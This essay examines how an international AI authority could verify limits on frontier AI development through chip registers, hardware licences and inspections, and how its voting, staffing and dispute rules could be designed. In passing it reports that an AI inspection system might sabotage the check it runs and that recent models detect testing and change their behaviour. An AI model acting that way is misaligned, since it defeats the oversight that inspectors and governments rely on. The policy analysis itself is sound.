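Inspectors need some information to do their work, but what they can learn should be limited because the United States used UNSCOM for spying. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets such limits through managed access. During a challenge inspection, the host may remove sensitive papers, log off computers and restrict inspectors to some rooms, which they pick at random. It may also restrict sample analysis to testing for banned chemicals. If it withholds access, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors in another way. Governments have so far tried these rules only in exercises.

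An information barrier goes further, because a machine processes the secret data and shows the inspector only whether the item passed. From 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a way to check plutonium from dismantled warheads without revealing the warheads' design. A detector would measure the radiation from a sealed container, and a computer would compare the result with agreed values, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. The inspector would see only a green or a red light.

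Neither side could easily trust the machine, because the owner feared it might leak the measurements and the inspector feared the owner had rigged it to show a green light. The work ended in 2002, and neither country ever put warhead material through the system.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) proposes a similar barrier for software. An AI system would read all the code, experiment logs and research documents at a company and report only findings about compliance, such as the use of a new training algorithm. Inspectors would still need proof that the system had read everything and that nobody had tricked it. Scher adds that the system might itself try to sabotage the check.

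A chip register needs less trust. Belfield proposes a unique identity for every advanced chip, a record of each change of owner, and random audits. To keep the register from becoming a list of targets, a government could hold the full list and give the authority only a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters an entry. Inspectors would then ask to see randomly chosen entries. If 5 per cent of the entries were false, 60 checks would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.95<sup>60</sup>). Random checks cannot find chips missing from the list, so inspectors would also have to compare the total with the sales records of the few manufacturers.

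### One data centre, with and without access to the code

Suppose a company has 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and declares one training run of 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the run would be legal with approval and monitoring, because the ban starts at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The company reports that the run took 15 days and that it used the chips to answer customers' questions for the rest of a 30-day month.

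With computation accounting alone, the inspector knows how many chips there are and when they were busy. An H100 can perform about 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, so 1,000 of them running at full speed for 30 days could perform about 2.6 × 10<sup>24</sup>. At 40 per cent of that speed, a plausible rate for training, the total would be about 1.03 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The declared run accounts for about half of that. The inspector cannot tell whether the rest went to customers, to a second run, or to a longer first run that exceeded the limit.

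There would be no doubt if the company had fewer than about 390 chips, because they could not reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations in a month even at full speed. Accounting can also show clearly whether a data centre that should be idle is running, so it is much better suited to the short suspension Bostrom suggests than to a permanent system of limits.

With full access to code, data and logs, the inspector can see what the other half of the computing power did. But the inspector also sees the company's methods and perhaps its customers' messages, and could copy the model. Methods are valuable to rivals, and an inspector could remember one without taking any documents. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given result about sevenfold.

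| | Computation accounting | Code review behind a barrier | Full access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did a run cross the limit? | Unclear at 1,000 chips | Yes or no, if the system sees every job | Yes or no |
| Did the company use a banned method? | Unknown | Yes or no, without the method | Yes or no, with the method |
| Does the model hide dangerous abilities? | Unknown | Unknown | Often still unclear |
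| What could an inspector leak? | Number of chips and busy periods | The verdict | Code, data and the model |

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) points out that recent models can detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour, and that access to a model's weights and training logs does not solve this. An authority therefore should not demand every secret in the hope of becoming certain that a model is safe.

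Limited access is also not enough to enforce a ban on research. Scher cites a study of the methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese language model DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of those methods with computing power equal to fewer than eight H100s, and the draft treaty would let anyone keep twice that number unmonitored. Scher's catalogue also lists measures that could uncover such work, including search warrants, undercover operations, lie detectors and monitoring software on researchers' computers. A treaty that bans research would need some of these, while one that only limits large training runs could rely mainly on counting chips.

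### Chips that need several governments' approval

Some designers want to build the limits into the chips. A chip could run large jobs only with a current licence, a code that expires after perhaps a month. Cryptographers can split the power to sign licences among several governments, so that no government can issue one alone.

If *m* of *n* governments must sign, any *n* − *m* + 1 of them can block a licence by refusing. With five governments and three required signatures, three refusals are enough. If the United States and China were the only signers and both had to sign, either could stop every controlled chip in the world by not signing. It would be safer to let chips run by default and stop only on a jointly signed order. Neither government alone could then switch off other countries' chips, but each could block an order against its own.

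Buyers would also have to trust that the manufacturer had not kept a secret key. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspicions that its H20 chips contained tracking or remote shutdown functions, which Nvidia denied.

The technology was still immature in 2025 and 2026. Nvidia's recent chips can produce signed reports about their own settings, and in December 2025 the company said it had built optional software to help customers check where their chips were. But in October 2025, academic researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to steal signing keys from protected servers, and could then fake the reports used to verify the chips inside them. Someone with physical control of the server can carry out this attack, and in an inspection the company or government under suspicion would have that control.

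Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that remote checks were at an early stage and that owners could decline to update their chips' software. They therefore proposed to begin by giving inspectors continuing physical access to the chips. Scher's 2026 catalogue lists 28 possible ways to check limits on research, ranked by informal judgement, and some are not ready for use. Until the hardware improves, an AI authority would have to send people into data centres, where protecting secrets would depend largely on managed access and on who employed the inspectors.

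## Limits on who can steer an AI authority

Even if a treaty confines an AI authority to a short list of tasks, one government could still control how it carries them out. Other safeguards therefore cover who employs the inspectors, who funds the authority, who chooses and removes the director-general, who votes, who hears complaints and who may leave. Most of them are meant to counter a method that governments have used to capture an older body.

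### Staff, money and the director-general

Governments can gain control of inspections by lending the inspectors, as the United States did with UNSCOM, the UN body that inspected Iraq's weapons programmes in the 1990s. Its successor, UNMOVIC, prevented this by employing inspectors on UN contracts and accepting intelligence from governments without sharing any in return.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would require written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both physically at the site, for any training run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The two governments would also interview AI researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The treaty's technical body, which acts as a secretariat, would have to pass everything it learned to both governments, unfiltered. A Brazilian university training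 a model in this range would in effect open its code and data to the American and Chinese governments.

Scher and colleagues realistically expect the American and Chinese governments to insist on their own analysis. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the treaty on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave third countries more protection. Under that draft, an agency would employ the inspectors and could share information about a declared training run only if the run broke the treaty. Negotiators could combine the two versions by having Americans and Chinese inspect each other and the authority's own staff inspect everyone else.

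Assessed dues, which members owe under a fixed formula, make it harder to buy influence with voluntary gifts, but they don't help if a large member stops paying. Under the current draft, only council members pay, on a scale they set themselves. If they split the cost equally, either could remove half the budget, and the authority would need a reserve of six months' spending to cover a year without that money. The OPCW aims for a reserve of about a tenth of its yearly budget.

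A body funded by fees depends less on governments. The World Intellectual Property Organization gets more than 90 per cent of its income from people who apply for patents and trademarks. An AI authority could charge a fee on each advanced chip, collected from the few companies that make them. The drawback is that the authority would gain money from every extra chip it brought under its rules.

The director-general needs protection from governments that threaten dismissal or offer a second term. Under the draft, the council appoints the director-general for four years, renewable once, and can recall them without stating a reason. Anyone hoping for a second term would have to please both governments throughout the first. A longer, non-renewable term would remove that incentive.

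The president of the European Central Bank serves eight years and cannot be reappointed, and only the EU's Court of Justice can remove them, for serious misconduct or incapacity. The court also protects the governors of national central banks. In February 2018 Latvia barred its governor, Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, from his duties during a bribery investigation. A year later the court annulled the ban because Latvia had not produced enough evidence. In 2023 a Latvian court convicted Rimšēvičs of bribery, so this kind of protection can also keep a bad official in office. That is still better protection than Bustani had at the OPCW, where he won his case against his removal only after his successor had taken over.

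### A tribunal that can hear states

Bustani could sue because he had an employment contract. A state that thinks an AI authority has exceeded its powers would need a court with jurisdiction over the authority itself, and the International Court of Justice has no such jurisdiction.

The International Seabed Authority, which licenses mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters, offers a precedent for letting judges review an AI authority's decisions. Under the 1982 convention on the law of the sea, a state can bring the Seabed Authority before a special chamber of judges and argue that it exceeded or misused its powers. Mining companies can also bring some disputes there. The judges may not replace its discretion with their own or strike down its rules in general. An AI tribunal could have the same limits. It could rule that an order against a data centre fell outside the treaty without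 deciding how dangerous the model was.

Governments can disable a tribunal by refusing to appoint judges. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body needed three members to hear an appeal, and every appointment required consensus. The United States blocked new appointments from 2017, and by December 2019 only one member was left. Judges on an AI tribunal should therefore stay in office until their replacements take office.

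Scher and colleagues' draft includes no tribunal. A state accused of a breach must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that fails, the Executive Council decides. It can require more monitoring, make a state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend sabotage or military action. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the council as a possible "neutral arbitrator", but in any dispute about the United States or China, the accused state would be a member. The Chemical Weapons Convention, one of the models for this procedure, encourages members to take disputes to the International Court of Justice, but the draft has no such clause.

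### A council of two

The Executive Council would start with two members, the United States and China, which would have to agree on every active decision. Either could veto the technical body. Scher and colleagues write that the council emulates the IAEA's Board of Governors, but its voting is much closer to that of the commissions that oversaw the American and Russian arms treaties. Wasil and colleagues report that those commissions also worked by consensus and settled disputes under START I. Under New START, Russia stopped meeting with the United States after October 2021, and there was no third member to continue the work.

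Suppose a director-general who keeps tightening limits wants to lower the 10<sup>24</sup> limit on training. Normally either government could veto the change. But if waiting would pose a security risk, the director-general may immediately change the training limits, the number of chips that triggers monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research. Any such change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

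The draft has no rule against reissuing the same change on the thirty-first day. If that is allowed, 13 orders in a row would keep a limit in force for a year, and 49 would cover a full four-year term. Brazil had this problem under its 1988 constitution, which let presidents issue decrees that lapsed after 30 days unless Congress approved them. Presidents reissued some of these decrees dozens of times. In 2001 Congress amended the constitution to ban reissuing a decree in the same legislative session. Rost cites a similar warning from the philosopher Giorgio Agamben that emergency powers tend to become normal and expand.

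A veto might stop the orders sooner, but the draft is unclear here too. One clause lets each council member veto the technical body's decisions, which could end an urgent order on its first day. Another keeps urgent changes in effect for 30 days. MIRI writes that they last "up to thirty days", which suggests that a veto can end them early. If so, the orders would continue only while both governments allowed them. Other countries would have no veto, but a ban on repeating an urgent change within a year would protect them.

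A second power has no time limit. If monitoring reveals worrying behaviour in a model, the technical body can pause the model's training run, or a class of runs, until it considers them safe. The United States or China could veto the pause, but a company in France or India would have to persuade one of them to do so.

Recalling the director-general requires consensus, so one member can keep a director-general in office until the term ends. Suppose the United States likes the director-general and China wants a new one. China can veto what the director-general does and refuse a second term, but it cannot use a veto to make the director-general open an inquiry or report an awkward finding. When the term ends, either government can block a successor, and the draft has no rule for filling a vacancy.

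China would still have its own inspectors and all the technical body's data, so it would probably learn of a cover-up. But it could not order a challenge inspection of an American data centre without American consent. Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed its voting rule. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless 31 of the OPCW council's 41 members oppose it.

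*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026), a study of veto powers, recommends mechanisms to stop powerful states from shielding themselves. The usual remedy is to bar a state from voting on its own case. That works badly in a council of two, because the accuser then decides alone.

If the United States and China agree, almost nothing in the draft can stop them. An amendment takes effect as soon as the council reaches consensus. Other countries can suggest changes, which the council may ignore, and attend a review conference every three years. The technical body may also permit training runs above the general limit if the director-general considers them safe. The two governments could therefore appoint an agreeable director-general, exempt their own projects and hold everyone else to the limit.

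They could also stop smaller runs abroad by withholding an inspector's signature. In the earlier version, 30 days without an answer counted as approval, though the agency could extend the deadline. The current draft has no deadline.

Scher and colleagues leave room for more council members, including states with special leverage over AI development. The Netherlands would be an obvious candidate, because the Dutch company ASML makes machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. A Dutch veto would prevent the other two members from dividing control of AI between themselves, but it would also let a third government block any inspection.

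### What a country loses by leaving

Countries that are outvoted, or have no vote, may want to leave. The draft allows withdrawal on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threaten a country's supreme interests. During that year, the country must help the others ensure it cannot develop dangerous AI afterwards. It must destroy every chip cluster above the 16-chip limit and its advanced chip-making equipment, or transfer them to a place the council approves. After leaving, it could still face sabotage or air strikes if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence.

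These terms are meant to prevent a repeat of North Korea's exit from the NPT. Under them, a country that wants to leave must also choose between obeying the council and losing its AI industry. Scher and colleagues considered stronger barriers, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips, but left them out.

The terms would be hardest to enforce against the two founders. If the United States left, China would be the only remaining council member, and the draft has no rule for replacing a member that leaves. China alone would then make decisions for the other parties.

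A milder arrangement could separate membership from inspection. Taiwan lost its place at the IAEA after the agency recognised the government in Beijing in 1971, yet inspectors still work there under an agreement between Taiwan, the United States and the agency. A country that left an AI treaty could likewise keep its chips as long as it kept admitting inspectors. It would lose its vote and any benefits of membership, but would not be bound by new rules it had not accepted. This would protect an honest country that objected to the authority's growth, while a country that wanted to build a banned system would still have to expel the inspectors, which would alert everyone else.

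### A board of 35 members

People who want an IAEA for AI, as Belfield does, might start from the agency's 35-member board. The IAEA requires a two-thirds majority to choose a director-general and approve the budget, and an AI authority could require one for every important decision. If the majority is counted over all 35 seats, a measure needs 24 votes to pass and 12 members can block it.

All three cases would then be different. An urgent limit would lapse after 30 days unless 24 members supported it. The United States would need 11 allies to block the recall of a director-general. The United States and China together would need 22 more votes to impose a rule on the others.

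The way abstentions count matters as much as the size of the majority. Only two of the nine IAEA votes on Iran between 2005 and 2026 reached 24 in favour. But if only votes for and against count, all nine pass easily, because none had more than three opponents. Requiring 24 votes in favour would let governments protect Iran by abstaining, while counting only votes for and against would let as few as 19 governments bind the other 16.

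A board of this kind could also outvote both leading AI powers, since the votes of 24 of the other 33 members would be enough, so neither government would be likely to join. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal review by a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how the International Seabed Authority failed to bring in the United States without weighted voting. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on rules built into AI chips, warns that a majority could throttle a type of chip used mainly by one state, or try to force a leading developer to share its technology. It predicts that major states will bargain for a veto.

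### Requiring two majorities

A double majority gives the leading states some protection without letting them rule alone. Many EU laws need the support of at least 55 per cent of member governments, representing at least 65 per cent of the population. The Seabed Authority divides its council into groups with different interests, and a majority in any group can block a decision.

Suppose an AI authority's board had five AI powers and 30 other members, and a measure needed two-thirds of each group. It would pass with votes from four of the AI powers and 20 of the others. A two-thirds vote of the whole board would also take 24 votes, but under the two-group rule any two AI powers could block a measure, and so could any 11 of the others.

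An urgent order would lapse unless both groups renewed it. The United States could protect a director-general with the help of one other AI power, but not alone. The United States and China could together block anything, but they would need two more AI powers and 20 of the other states to impose a rule.

The effect of a two-thirds rule depends on which states count as AI powers. If only the United States and China qualify, two-thirds means both of them, and each regains its veto. With five, everyone would seek the votes of the other three, and members would argue over admitting a sixth. A measurable test, such as the number of advanced chips in a country, would make that decision less arbitrary, but it would also reward countries for acquiring chips that the authority may be trying to limit.

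The table assumes that every member votes. The second row describes the council in the earlier version of the MIRI treaty, which has five permanent and ten elected members.

| Council or board | Votes to approve a lasting limit | Fewest votes that block it | Votes that protect a director-general from recall | Can the United States and China impose a limit alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two members by consensus | 2 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
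| 15 members, majority for limits, two-thirds for recall | 8 | 8 | 6 | No, they need 6 more |
| 35 members, two-thirds | 24 | 12 | 12 | No, they need 22 more |
| 5 AI powers and 30 others, two-thirds of each | 4 and 20 | 2 AI powers or 11 others | 2 AI powers or 11 others | No, they need 2 more AI powers and 20 others |

### Letting states halt each other's projects

Voting rules do not help if a government ignores the vote. A plan called multi-sovereign deterrence would give states a way to act outside the authority. Under the plan, an international organisation would gather most frontier computing power at a few monitored sites, far from cities, and develop advanced AI there. It could punish violations by cutting off access first to its models and then to computing power, and heavier penalties would require larger majorities.

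Member states could also halt projects, including the organisation's own. Roughly 30 per cent of them, acting together, could switch off chips remotely, though the threshold might be set higher. As a last resort, a state with the means could bomb a site. Because states would hold these powers, the organisation could never become the only body able to stop AI development, and no majority could protect a dangerous project.

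With 35 members, 30 per cent is 11 votes. This is the smaller states' best protection against an agreement between the United States and China, because 11 other members could halt an American or Chinese project that a majority had approved. They could also shut down the organisation's laboratories if one government was shielding a bad director-general. But they could not loosen a limit that a director-general had made too strict, because the switch can only stop things. They could only respond by threatening to halt the organisation's own work.

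The same low threshold also makes abuse easier. All nine of those resolutions on Iran had more than 11 supporters, so a bloc of that size is easy to assemble against an unpopular country. A project could keep running only if at least 25 of the 35 members refused to support a shutdown. Two hostile blocs could switch off each other's data centres until neither had any working. The plan also depends on switches that the United States, China and the chip manufacturers could not secretly disable, and nobody has yet shown that such switches would withstand tampering by a determined owner.

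Bombing would again favour strong states, because few countries could destroy a defended site in the United States or China, while both could strike almost anyone else. The organisation would also own frontier models. Its designers would limit its use of them to purposes such as safety and defence, and members would need to be able to check that it kept to that limit.

### The price of a veto

Forethought, drawing on the legal scholars Eric Posner and Alan Sykes, notes that requiring a larger majority makes it harder for some members of a body to exploit the others but slows decisions. Among 266 international organisations, about 45 per cent used majority voting, 35 per cent unanimity and 20 per cent weighted votes. Security bodies were more likely than others to choose unanimity.

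Delay would do more damage at an AI authority than at most security bodies. Scher and colleagues assume that the computation needed to train a given model falls by two-thirds each year. After a two-year deadlock, a training run at the 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP limit could therefore produce a model that would have needed 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP when the treaty began. A ban on AI research might slow this, but one council member could also block the updates that keep such a ban effective. The earlier MIRI version had a similar weakness, because any party could reject an amendment to the main text.

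Leaving out potential opponents is another way to avoid deadlock. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* tentatively favours an international project to build human-level AI. Forethought considers this less vulnerable to a Security Council stalemate than a UN-led project, but also less legitimate and less likely to include China.

Founders can limit the harm a veto can do by requiring different majorities for different decisions. On a 35-member board, any member might request an inspection, which would go ahead unless 24 voted to stop it. Twelve votes might be enough to freeze a training run for two weeks, and 24 might be needed to make the freeze permanent. Under these rules, one government could not block its own inspection, and twelve could respond quickly to an emergency.

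Twelve hostile governments could also freeze a rival's run every two weeks, so the ban on repeated emergency orders would have to apply to the board as well as the director-general. Voting thresholds that fall over time also need care. Intelsat, the satellite organisation that the United States helped to found in the 1960s, required 12.5 per cent of the votes in addition to the American share for important decisions. If a decision was still pending after 60 days, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent, which the United States could reach without any European support, so the Europeans could delay the decision but not stop it.
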